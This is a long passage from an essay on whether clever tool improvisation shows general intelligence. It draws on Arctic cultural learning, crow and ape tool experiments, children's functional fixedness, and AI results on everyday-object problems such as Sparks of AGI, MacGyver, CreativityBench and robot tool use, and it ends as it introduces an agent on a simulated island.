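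Asking why an igloo's blocks lean inward wouldn't reliably separate understanding from copying, because even human experts wouldn't always know the answer. Boyd and colleagues describe villages in Fiji where women avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. These taboos protect them from toxins, but the women give quite different explanations for them. A robot that set its blocks at the right angle but couldn't explain why would be in much the same position. A chatbot could give the correct reason because someone wrote it down, yet be unable to place a block.

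### Otto's notebook and the builder's drill

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a bolder claim, that some tools are literally parts of a mind. Their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* imagines two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. In their view, a process that would count as thinking inside the head still counts as thinking when it happens outside.

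Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, trusts its contents automatically and accepted them when he wrote them down. They don't count every useful object this way.

The drill probably fails this test. It turns a bit, but it stores no plan and doesn't help to decide where the next hole should go. The builder therefore deserves all the credit for the plan, though the drill helped make the holes. Sakiagak's saw comes slightly closer to passing, because he also tested the snow with it, and the Icebox mould comes closer still, because it replaces some of the builder's judgement. But someone who borrows the mould for a weekend hardly depends on it the way Otto depends on his notebook.

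A critic could reject this view and say that Otto's notebook is no more a part of him than a rope is part of a climber. The same disagreement arises over whether to test AI models with their tools. In either case, an evaluator who credits the user and tool together should claim the ability only for the two together, since a novice who builds well with the mould may be unable to build when it breaks.

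### The reply: learning from a culture is a general ability

A defender of general intelligence can accept most of this and point out that sled dogs lived alongside Inuit builders for centuries without learning to build snow houses. A person who grows up in the same camp can learn to build them, sew waterproof boots, read the ice and tell the group's stories. The ability to learn a culture's techniques, combine them and extend them is useful in almost every domain, so it looks like general intelligence. Boyd and colleagues concede part of this. They think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, and in 2011 they knew of no convincing example of another species accumulating techniques too complex for one individual to learn alone.

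The two Arctic cases also include impressive feats of learning. Amundsen needed only two winters to learn skills that had developed over many generations. The Polar Inuit adopted the lost tools immediately, and over the next half century they changed the broad Baffin Island kayak back into the slender West Greenland kind. The migrants adopted the Polar Inuit sledge because they judged it better than their own. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of species without cultural learning. Humans stand out more for how fast they produce new artefacts.

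Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, more directly credits general intelligence for the human settlement of deserts, tundra, forests and islands. He argues that general cognitive flexibility lets people assess a new environment and devise clothing, shelter and other responses to it. His account of general intelligence includes cumulative cultural learning, so his explanation overlaps by definition with the cultural one. He presents the claim as part of the usual case for valuing intelligence, a case he then attacks. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, and he doubts that humans, after about 300,000 years, have shown that it helps a species survive.

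Culture does seem to require some individual ability to get started. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* finds that social learning does not take hold among agents that know too little, because their behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying. The paper also cites evidence that cumulative culture appears only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving. But the necessary ability may be modest. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues that relatively weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population for generations, can produce things no single genius could invent.

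The ability may not depend mainly on reasoning, either. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary actions. Children copy all of the actions, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones, which makes them more efficient. But a child who copies everything can learn a technique that nobody present understands. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, instead emphasize social structure, arguing that the cognitive mechanisms behind cumulative culture evolved because hunter-gatherers moved often between camps and cooperated with non-relatives.

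### Telling the two accounts apart

One side attributes general intelligence to a general learning method applied to whatever data is available, while the other attributes it to a fairly ordinary learning method applied to data that is itself general, because generations of people have filled it with solutions to many kinds of problems. The moon landing fits both views. It was the work of brains that evolved in Africa and had never dealt with space, but the United States also relied heavily on German engineers who already had experience with rockets.

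It may be impossible to say how much of an achievement comes from the individual and how much from culture, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and argues that trial and error works best within arrangements such as apprenticeships.

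Researchers can still compare cases where either the learning method or inherited knowledge is roughly constant and the other varies. Dogs and children in the same camp have similar surroundings but different brains, and only the children learn to build. Franklin's sailors had brains like those of the Netsilik, but they hadn't been taught what the Netsilik knew about living in the Arctic. The learning method therefore explains more of the difference between species, and inherited knowledge explains more of the difference between human groups. A language model differs from a person in both respects, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

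An experiment could separate what an AI system's learning method contributes from what its training text contributes. A developer would train two identical models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection with everything about snow houses, domes and arches removed. Both would then try to build an igloo in a realistic simulation. If the second model found the spiral and the right profile after a few dozen collapses, its learning method would deserve much of the credit. Most of the credit would go to the written instructions if the model kept failing until someone gave it Stefansson's page. The filtering would be difficult because arches also appear in writing about bridges, cathedrals and eggs.

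Another experiment could test what a group adds. Researchers would give one agent 100 attempts at the igloo and ten agents ten attempts each, with each agent leaving notes for the next. If the lone agent did just as well, culture would seem to be mainly a way to make up for short human lives, which a machine may not need. If the ten agents did better, the researchers could repeat the test without notes to see whether the advantage came from passing on knowledge or from having ten fresh starts.

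## Whether clever tool use requires general intelligence: animals and children

Most igloo builders were taught, but some animals seem to invent clever tools without a teacher. These animals offer a direct test of whether a narrow mechanism, such as an inherited habit of handling sticks, can produce clever tool use. If it can, a feat like building an igloo with a drill doesn't require general intelligence, and people who treat improvisation as the mark of general intelligence need further evidence. The difficult cases are animals that solve a new problem with an unfamiliar material. Bees and beavers don't settle the question, because their hives and dams clearly aren't improvised.

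### Betty's hook

The best-known case is Betty, a New Caledonian crow kept at the University of Oxford. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment in which Betty and a male crow had to choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight wire into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

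The researchers then gave the two birds only a straight piece of garden wire. The birds got the food in ten trials, nine times by Betty with a wire she had bent and once by the male with a straight wire. Weir and colleagues counted only trials in which a bird got the food, and excluded seven in which a bird dropped the wire into the tube and couldn't get it back. "Nine out of ten" is therefore the share of successes that involved a bent wire, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

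Betty bent the wire by wedging one end in sticky tape or holding it in her feet, then pulling the other end sideways with her beak. In all but one case, she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average. She was unfamiliar with wire, and her only experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. She had used ready-made hooks but had not seen anyone bend one. Chimpanzees in earlier experiments had repeatedly failed to straighten a piece of piping to reach an apple unless someone coached them.

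Weir and colleagues claimed only that at least one of their birds could modify a tool in a new way for a specific task. They thought Betty had probably learned something useful from handling other objects. But her way of bending seemed unlikely to work with natural materials, so they found it hard to see how she could have acquired it in the wild.

### A habit from the wild

That last assumption was wrong. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) reported in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* that 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems to get food out of holes in logs. Biologists already knew that the crows break off a side branch and carve the joint into a hook. Unexpectedly, ten of the birds also bent the shaft. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One pushed its tools against hard surfaces, and another wedged them into holes and pulled the shaft sideways,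 as Betty had done with her wire.

The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants. A hard pull that leaves a slight curve in a stem leaves a pronounced bend in garden wire. Betty had lived in the wild as a young bird before her capture, and she may have treated the wire as she would have treated a stick, in which case the hook was largely due to the softness of the metal.

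In 2002, the natural reading was that Betty saw what shape she needed and devised a way to make it. After 2016, researchers knew more about what she brought to the task, and could explain most of what she did as a routine she already had.

The routine may not be the whole explanation. Betty usually tried the straight wire before bending it, which suggests that she was responding to failure and not just bending whatever she picked up. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) describes later experiments in which she had to bend some aluminium strips and unbend others. She developed different techniques for the two tasks over several trials. Rutz and colleagues accept that she may have had some causal understanding, but they point out that the original experiment lacked a simple control, a task that did not require bending the wire. If she had bent it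 anyway, habit would have been the better explanation. Betty died in 2005, so nobody can run that test with her.

Other evidence suggests that New Caledonian crows' skills are fairly specialised. Some populations cut stepped, pointed tools from pandanus leaves. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of animal tool use, reports that captive adults without experience of these tools don't make them when given the leaves, even though they are already proficient with sticks.

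Rooks are harder to explain this way. Biologists have not seen them use foraging tools in the wild, but in a 2009 experiment led by Nathan Emery, rooks also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket, according to the University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt 'clever crow' rethink*. Rutz and colleagues consider this the most compelling case of an animal inventing a hook, although they note that rooks might bend materials when they build nests. If nest building doesn't explain the behavior, the rooks had an ability that did not evolve for tool use, though it could still be much narrower than general intelligence.

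### Moving food past a hole

A bent wire is hard to interpret because an observer can't see what the bird understands. Researchers designed the trap-tube task to test such understanding. The experimenter puts food in a clear horizontal tube, next to a hole that opens into a small container, the trap. To push the food out, the animal has to insert a stick at the end farther from the food, because pushing from the nearer end sends the food into the trap.

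In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave the task to four capuchin monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each, three still performed at chance. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 trials.

Rb might have understood that food falls through holes, or it might have learned the rule "use the end farther from the food", which always works when the hole is in the middle. Researchers tell these explanations apart by altering the apparatus so that the two predict different behaviour.

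| Altered version | An animal following the rule | An animal that understands holes |
|---|---|---|
| The hole is off-centre, with the food between the hole and the middle of the tube | Pushes the food into the trap | Uses the nearer end and gets the food |
| The tube is upside down, so the trap is harmless | Still uses the farther end | Can use either end |
| The trap is in its usual place, but the tube has no hole | Still uses the farther end | Can use either end |

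With the hole off-centre, Rb got the food in only 20% of trials, because it kept using the farther end. Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that it was following a rule based on distance. But Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found two chimpanzees that succeeded well above chance, and used a further experiment to rule out the distance rule. They favoured the explanation that these chimpanzees understood how their actions moved the food. The two made a few errors when the hole moved, though, so they may have quickly swapped one rule for another.

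The upside-down tube is less informative than it looks. Some animals kept avoiding the harmless trap, which researchers took as a sign of rule-following. But avoiding it has no disadvantage, so an animal that understood the trap might do the same. Adult humans, who surely understand holes, also tend to avoid harmless ones. When researchers showed 19 adults drawings of a related problem, in which a rake could drag food along a table, at least 15 chose the rake on the side without a hole, even though the hole on the other side could not have caught the food.

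Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, therefore used a false trap that looked the same as the real one but had no hole above it. They tested eight apes that had already solved the ordinary task. Four stopped avoiding the trap once the hole was gone, which suggests they had been paying attention to the hole. The other four kept avoiding it, and their behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason as before.

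Their second experiment did not involve a stick, so a habit of inserting sticks could not help. An experimenter hid food under one of two upside-down cups and slid each cup across a platform, one over an open hole and the other over a hole with a clear cover. Food under the first cup would have fallen through the hole, so only the second cup could still have food under it. Of 31 apes, 22 chose correctly on their first trial, compared with 11 when opaque pieces covered both holes. They did no better than chance when the experimenter opened the hole only after moving the cups, so they weren't just avoiding cups near holes. This is the best evidence here that apes know something about what holes do.

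Crows can have partial knowledge of this kind. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, found that three of six crows could solve a tube with two possible traps. These three still avoided the working trap when incidental features of the apparatus changed. But they failed when both traps had holes and one had no base, so that food would drop through it and out of the tube. They had learned that food is lost in holes, which was more flexible than Rb's rule, but they didn't understand that gravity was the reason.

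Daniel Povinelli, one of the most sceptical psychologists to have run chimpanzee experiments, doubts that researchers can settle such disputes this way. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), he describes comparative psychologists as stuck on intractable problems that they mostly don't acknowledge. He may be too pessimistic, since the altered tubes did rule out some explanations, though they can only exclude rules that somebody has thought of.

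### Children who don't think of a hook

Young children struggle with a tool-making task like the one Betty the crow solved, though they should do much better than crows if clever tool use required only general intelligence. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) adapted Betty's task for children, who could win a sticker by lifting a bucket out of a tall tube. Children aged 4 to 7 picked a hook when one was available. But 3- to 5-year-olds consistently failed when they had to make the hook themselves, and children did not reach mature levels of performance until about age eight.

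The children could bend the material well enough to make a hook, and even three-year-olds readily did so after someone showed them how. In a later experiment, only 2 of 24 four- and five-year-olds made a hook unaided, but 19 more did so after a demonstration. Among six- and seven-year-olds, 8 of 27 managed it alone and another 18 after a demonstration.

According to *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, shyness about handling the materials doesn't explain why young children rarely bend the wire, and telling them to make something doesn't solve the problem. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* notes that children in Bushman communities, who have to make their own playthings more often than children surrounded by manufactured objects, also rarely bend the wire before the age of eight.

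These children seem to have all the knowledge they need, since they know that the material bends and recognise a hook as the right tool when they see one. *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014) reports that older children could put the parts of the solution together but had trouble bringing them to mind, while younger children couldn't put the parts together even when the experimenters provided them. So an idea that looks simple in hindsight, like the row of drilled holes in the snow, can be hard to come up with even for someone who knows every fact it depends on.

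The comparison with Betty is not quite fair, because she had used ready-made hooks before she bent one. Whalley, Cutting and Beck gave children similar experience in 2017. According to the University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation*, children who had first used a ready-made hook were significantly more likely to solve the problem, and 4- to 7-year-olds did at least as well as crows and their relatives. With similar experience, children and crows perform about equally well with the wire, even though a five-year-old can hold a conversation and learn the rules of a new game from a few sentences, abilities that no crow has shown.

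Many young children also fail the trap-tube task. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning From Others' Mistakes?*, found that 3- and 4-year-olds had difficulty with it and tended to copy an adult's actions whether or not those actions helped. Children aged 5 and 6 mastered it.

### When knowledge gets in the way

Adults can miss a new use for an object because they know its usual one too well, which psychologists call functional fixedness. Karl Duncker demonstrated it with a problem published in 1935. He asked people to fix a candle to a wall using only matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People found this very difficult when the tacks were in the box, but they solved it faster and more often when the box was empty. When the box held the tacks, people saw it as a container and didn't think of using it as a shelf.

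German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, turned this into a problem about a toy bear that could not reach a high shelf. Each child could help the bear using building blocks, a pencil, a ball, a few other small objects and a wooden box. A tower of blocks alone was too short, so the child had to turn the box over and build the tower on top of it. The other objects started inside the box for half of the 60 children and beside it for the other half.

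| Age | Objects inside the box: solved | Average time | Objects beside the box: solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45 seconds | 80% | 56 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 114 seconds | 90% | 51 seconds |
| 7 | 40% | 115 seconds | 89% | 29 seconds |

The older children were faster when the box was empty, but when it was full, the five-year-olds who solved the problem took less than half as long as the older children who did. Each percentage from this experiment is based on only nine or ten children, but German and Defeyter report that they repeated it with 100. In the repeat, 64% of the younger children used the box when it was full and 65% when it was empty, compared with 18% and 89% of the seven-year-olds.

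German and Defeyter suggest that young children think an object is for whatever someone wants to do with it, while older children and adults tie it more closely to the purpose it was made for. They doubt the alternative explanation that five-year-olds don't yet know what boxes are for, because children can demonstrate the uses of everyday objects from about the age of two. *One Function One Tool?*, a review, concludes that functional fixedness appears at around six and continues to develop into adulthood, probably in more than one culture.

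An adult who knows what a drill is for could therefore be slower than a young child to try it on snow, but the child would be worse at nearly every other part of building an igloo. Even in humans, improvising with tools may not be a single skill. Five-year-olds do well with the bear's box and badly with Betty's wire, perhaps because they can use the box as it is but have to reshape the wire.

### Range and transfer

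Betty's hooks could have come largely from a specialised disposition, so making a clever tool doesn't establish general intelligence. The failures of the children, and of the adults with the candle, matter at least as much for judging AI systems. These children and adults could learn a wide range of things but still missed solutions that seem obvious once someone points them out, so a system that never thinks of using the drill could also be generally intelligent.

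A defender of general intelligence can reply that both arguments focus on single tasks, whereas humans stand out for the range of problems they solve and how readily they apply a solution from one problem to another. Humans do have the greater range, since they use far more kinds of tools than any other species and make almost all of them.

The evidence on transfer is more mixed. Mulcahy and Call gave ten apes a trap-tube that let them pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. Three learned to avoid the trap, and they stopped avoiding it when it was upside down, which suggests that they weren't following a fixed rule. But the same three failed when they had to push. Pulling and pushing involve the same hole and the same food, so an adult human who understood one would probably manage the other.

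Martin-Ordas and Call looked for transfer by comparing how well the same apes did on four trap tasks. If the apes had a general understanding of traps, those that did well on one task should have done well on the rest. Only two of the six pairs of tasks showed a significant correlation, of 0.49 and 0.42. Squared, these mean that the paired tasks shared about 24% and 18% of their variation. The other four correlations were close to zero. Each comparison involved only 17 to 24 apes, so a modest link could have gone undetected, and the 0.42 is borderline. Differences in the movements each task required could also have hidden some shared understanding.

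Some animals transfer what they learn. The three crows that solved the tube with two traps went on to solve a version on a table, which looked different but worked on the same principle. Martin-Ordas and Call describe chimpanzees that either avoided a trap or pushed food into it, depending on whether the trap would keep the food or release it. Young children, however, can be poor at transfer. *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* reports that three-year-olds carry the right idea from one toolmaking task to a similar one, but mostly fail to shape the tool correctly. Humans and other animals therefore seem to differ in degree, at least on tasks this simple, and the difference grows as children get older.

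Some of that growth comes from culture. An adult who makes a hook for Betty's bucket has seen coat hooks, fish hooks and crochet hooks, and only has to remember one. People with no hooks to copy may have taken a very long time to invent them. According to *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, the earliest definite evidence of a fish hook comes from East Timor and is only 16,000 to 23,000 years old, although older hooks may have rotted away or still be buried.

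## How AI systems do on problems with everyday objects

People also argue about AI systems on the basis of single clever answers. One of the best known is in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023 after testing an early version of GPT-4. They asked the model how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, which would stand point up on the bottle cap.

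The answer's one good idea is that a square of eggs can share a load. If the laptop and bottle weigh 3 kilograms together, each egg carries about a third of a kilogram, which a hen's egg can bear. But the plan has nothing to stop the eggs from rolling. They also differ in height, so a stiff laptop would rest mainly on the tallest few. A reader might miss both problems, though someone who tried the plan would soon run into them.

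Bubeck and colleagues used the stacking problem as one of many examples, along with problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI, but conceded that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so outsiders couldn't tell how new any of the problems were to it. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

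Marcus's objection is that the egg problem, or a similar one, may have been in GPT-4's training data, which is known as contamination. Nobody outside OpenAI could rule this out, though the objection doesn't show that it happened. Later researchers tried to improve on this test by using many problems, scoring people on the same problems, or using a simulation to check whether a solution worked.

### The Virtual Tools game

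Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum had already built a test of the last kind in 2020. In their Virtual Tools game, the player sees a two-dimensional scene, such as a ball on a ledge with a container below. The player picks one of three oddly shaped objects and drops it somewhere in the scene, which then plays out under simulated gravity. If the ball doesn't end up in the goal, the scene resets and the player can try again. Different levels require different strategies, such as launching the ball with a makeshift catapult, propping something up or knocking a support away.

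People solved most levels in a few attempts. To explain how, Allen and colleagues wrote a three-stage program called "sample, simulate, update".

1. It samples a possible action, which consists of a tool and a place to drop it. It favours places near objects that could move, since dropping a tool in an empty corner rarely does anything.
2. It simulates the action in an internal physics engine. The engine is deliberately a little inaccurate, because people's predictions are too. If the imagined result looks good enough, the program tries the action in the game, and otherwise it samples another.
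3. It updates its preferences after each result, real or imagined, so that it becomes more likely to sample actions like those that nearly worked.

The program needed about as many attempts as people did and tended to have difficulty with the same levels. It matched people less well when Allen and colleagues removed any of its three stages. They also tested a deep-learning agent that had practised on many randomly generated levels but had no internal simulation, and it did much worse.

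This supports the idea that people improvise by imagining what would happen, but the program's designers gave it a physics engine, so it didn't have to learn how objects fall and collide. By Chollet's standard, it started with very strong priors. A builder who wanted to test the row of drilled holes the same way would need a mental model of how packed snow breaks, and few people who have never cut snow would have a good one.

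### MACGYVER: problems in words

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on a much wider range of situations, but only in writing. Its dataset of 1,683 problems is named after the same television series as the MacGyver Test but doesn't use that test's formal definitions.

GPT-4 wrote the problems in three rounds. It first described an everyday difficulty and some available objects, guided by a list of more than 50 places and activities. It then added details, such as an object's size or material, to rule out an earlier solution. Finally, it added objects that were probably useless. The later rounds made the problems harder for GPT-4 itself. On a sample of 200, the share of its answers that were workable and efficient fell from 39.1% after the first round to 25.4% after the third.

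Human checkers judged 1,306 of the finished problems solvable. About 82% of these required using an object for a purpose it wasn't made for. The other 377 problems had no solution, and the right response was to explain why.

In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave. The guest has a kettle, a hairdryer, an iron and foil, along with socks, a robe, a mug and a notepad. For food safety, the iron must not touch the pizza.

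The iron, kettle and hairdryer all produce heat. The iron is the most promising because it is flat and hot, like a frying pan, but the rule against contact seems to exclude it. The foil solves this problem because it keeps the iron off the food and is thin enough to let heat through. The human answer that Tian and colleagues print is to wrap the pizza in foil and iron it. GPT-4 also proposed wrapping the pizza in foil, but heating it with steam from the kettle, which might work slowly if the guest could keep the kettle boiling. Both answers make sensible use of the foil, but the human one is better because it relies on the foil to make the iron usable.

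### How people and models scored

Tian and colleagues gave 323 of the problems to 252 people in Britain, who typed their answers without seeing or touching any of the objects. Seven language models answered the same problems. Human graders judged every answer and separated efficient solutions from ones that merely worked. In the graders' instructions, Duncker's solution to the candle problem counts as efficient. Sticking the candle to the wall with melted wax and standing the box underneath to catch the drips works, but takes more effort.

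The table gives results for one answer per problem. For people, that answer was picked at random from the answers given to that problem.

| | Efficient solution | Workable but inefficient | Correctly judged unsolvable | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.6% | 27.6% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 | 24.8% | 35.5% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude 2 | 14.0% | 22.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 11.7% | 28.0% | 2.3% | 42.0% |
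| PaLM 2 | 14.7% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.8% | 15.4% | 11.4% | 40.6% |

People's small lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from the unsolvable problems. GPT-4 gave a workable solution to 60.3% of all problems and people to 55.2%, a gap that Tian and colleagues suspect may be due to functional fixedness. But GPT-4 rarely recognised that a problem couldn't be solved. Assuming the sample had the same share of unsolvable problems as the full dataset, people recognised about 44% of the unsolvable ones and GPT-4 about 9%.

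That weakness would matter for the igloo problem. After a windless snowfall, a model should say that an igloo can't be built with a drill, because the snow won't hold together in blocks. A model that always finds a plan would instead offer one that seems resourceful but fails when the builder tries it.

People and GPT-4 also went wrong in different ways. People tended either to solve a problem well or to fail completely, often because they lacked specialised knowledge. One person gave up when asked to rid flowers of aphids with garlic, dish soap and a few other things. GPT-4 had information about garlic and aphids, but many of its answers were partly right or clumsy. Tian and colleagues examined 200 of its unworkable solutions and found that the most common error, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a way that its properties don't allow, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses. Other solutions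 defeated their own purpose, such as cutting a comforter into smaller pieces to save space when packing. GPT-4 also proposed putting a shoe box inside a DVD case.

When graders counted only the best answer to each problem, people got 98.8% right and GPT-4 got 92.3%, so for nearly every problem, someone in a small group knew what to do. This fits the view that know-how belongs partly to groups. It also makes "human level" ambiguous, because GPT-4 scored close to a random individual but further from the best of several people.

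These models are all from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. Graders also judged the solutions in the dataset by reading them, a limitation that remains with newer models.

### CreativityBench: choosing the right part

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) designed *CreativityBench* so that a program could mark answers without relying on a grader's opinion of how clever they sound. They began with a database of 3,816 objects from eight household settings, such as kitchens and bedrooms. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, divided the objects into 26,238 parts and described each part's properties. Some properties are fixed, such as shape and rigidity, and others change, such as whether something is wet or full. For instance, a vacuum-cleaner bag can store things when empty and serve as a cushion when full.

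The model then listed what each part could be used for, giving 157,427 affordances in all. The database records each affordance as

f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r)

- a is the action, such as cutting.
- C_u is what the user must do to the object first. A drinking glass has no cutting edge until someone breaks it.
- C_e is what the surroundings must provide. Focusing light through glass requires a source of light.
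- C_r is what must be true of the thing acted on. Glass cuts only materials softer than itself.

Each affordance is either a normal use or an "emergency" use, such as prying open a sealed box with the tip of a key. Each emergency use has a rating from 1 to 5 for how natural it is.

A similar entry for the drill could list the drill as the object, the bit as the part, and perforating a line as the action. The user must first fit a long bit, the surroundings must be cold enough to keep the blocks frozen, and the snow must be hard enough to break along the line. A solver who says only "use the drill" has the right object but leaves out the part, the action, and the conditions that make the idea work.

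To make each problem, the researchers picked an affordance from the database, and GPT-5.2 wrote a first-person story in which that affordance was the best solution. A language model then checked whether another part of the same object, or any other object in the scene, would work better. If not, 3 to 12 other objects were added to the scene as distractors. This produced about 14,000 problems, each with one official answer.

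### Ten models and ten people

A model is given the story and a description of every part of every object. It has to name an object and a part and explain how to use them. Two of the scores depend only on whether the object and part match the official answer. If both match, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rates the explanation out of 5.

| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Explanation (out of 5) |
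|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% | 2.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% | 2.8 |

On average, models chose the right object 51.5% of the time but the right part only 19.1% of the time. Random guessing would get roughly 14% and 2%, assuming that scenes of each size are equally common and objects have about seven parts each. So the models are fairly good at identifying which object might help, but much worse at identifying which part of it to use.

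Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, found the official answer more often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 gave much better explanations when it did find it. Qian and colleagues conclude that general reasoning and the discovery of new uses are separate abilities. Within the Qwen family, greater size helped little beyond the middle model. The score rose from 18.8% with the smallest model to 24.8% with the middle one and 25.9% with the largest.

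The results for people make these conclusions less secure. Ten people with a background in science or engineering tried 100 of the problems and matched the official object and part only 14.6% of the time, less often than nine of the ten models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of keeping so many written properties in mind, which seems plausible, since people don't normally choose everyday objects by reading a table of 75 properties. But the participants did worse than even a small language model, so the test can't show that models lack an ability these people have.

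The official answers may be part of the difficulty. People who saw them rated their persuasiveness at 3.58 out of 5 on average, which is good but lower than one would expect for the single best solution. GPT-5.2 wrote the problems and the database behind them, yet it chose the official answer only 18.2% of the time. A story written backwards from an unusual use may have several reasonable solutions, but the solver gets credit for only one. Gemini, acting as judge, preferred the official answer to the models' wrong ones more than 95% of the time, but it had seen the official justification.

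Comparisons between versions of the test depend less on the answer key. Models did worse when the intended use was rare and when the scene had more objects. Surprisingly, they did better when the distractors could be used in similar ways to the right object. Qian and colleagues suggest that several sharp objects together may be a clue that the problem is about cutting.

In the variation most relevant to the drill, models had to ask for each object's description instead of receiving them all at the start, which is closer to searching a shed. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 14.2% to 8.3%. GPT-5.2 took only 2.6 turns on average before answering. When it chose the wrong object altogether, it had asked about the right one just 8.3% of the time. It seems to have answered with an early idea instead of checking more objects. In the version with all the descriptions,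 telling models to reason step by step about parts and properties made little difference.

In a sample of the failures, the most common cause was that models chose objects with the wrong shape, material or mechanics, or described objects as having features they didn't have. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with the stapler in 2023. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra are not among the ten models, so the scores may well understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

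### From a plan to a cup of coffee

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a robot enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, then work out which buttons to press. Writing well about the task isn't enough to pass. Most adults could pass this test but couldn't build an igloo, so failing to make the coffee would show that a robot lacks an ability most people have.

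The coffee test requires a robot to work in an unknown kitchen and figure out for itself how to use the machine there. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, has made progress on each part separately. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, controlled wheeled robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Its π*0.6 model, from November 2025, controlled a robot that made espresso drinks on a professional machine for 13 hours, but the robot had practised that task, and people had demonstrated it and corrected its mistakes.

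Robots have also become better at handling unfamiliar tools. *SimToolReal* (2026) describes a robot hand trained entirely in simulation on many randomly generated, tool-like shapes. Without further training, the hand then used 12 real tools from six categories in 24 tasks. This is a considerable advance in dexterity, but the hand only moves a tool through a series of target positions, and doesn't decide what the tool is for or where it should go.

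*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a program that makes more of the decisions itself, using GPT-4 to turn a written instruction into code for a robot. In one task, a four-legged robot had to get from one sofa to another, and it pushed a surfboard over the gap to make a bridge. The language model chose the surfboard, while the researchers supplied the robot's basic movements and the positions of the objects. An igloo-building robot would need to combine the language model's ability to choose tools with the trained hand's dexterity and a sense of touch good enough to tell firm snow from loose, and showing these abilities in separate machines doesn't show that they would work together in the cold.

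### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of dexterity by giving a language model a simulated body. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, running in the programming assistant Claude Code, to a character on a small virtual island, and called the agent Eko. The island had platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point was called the Spire.

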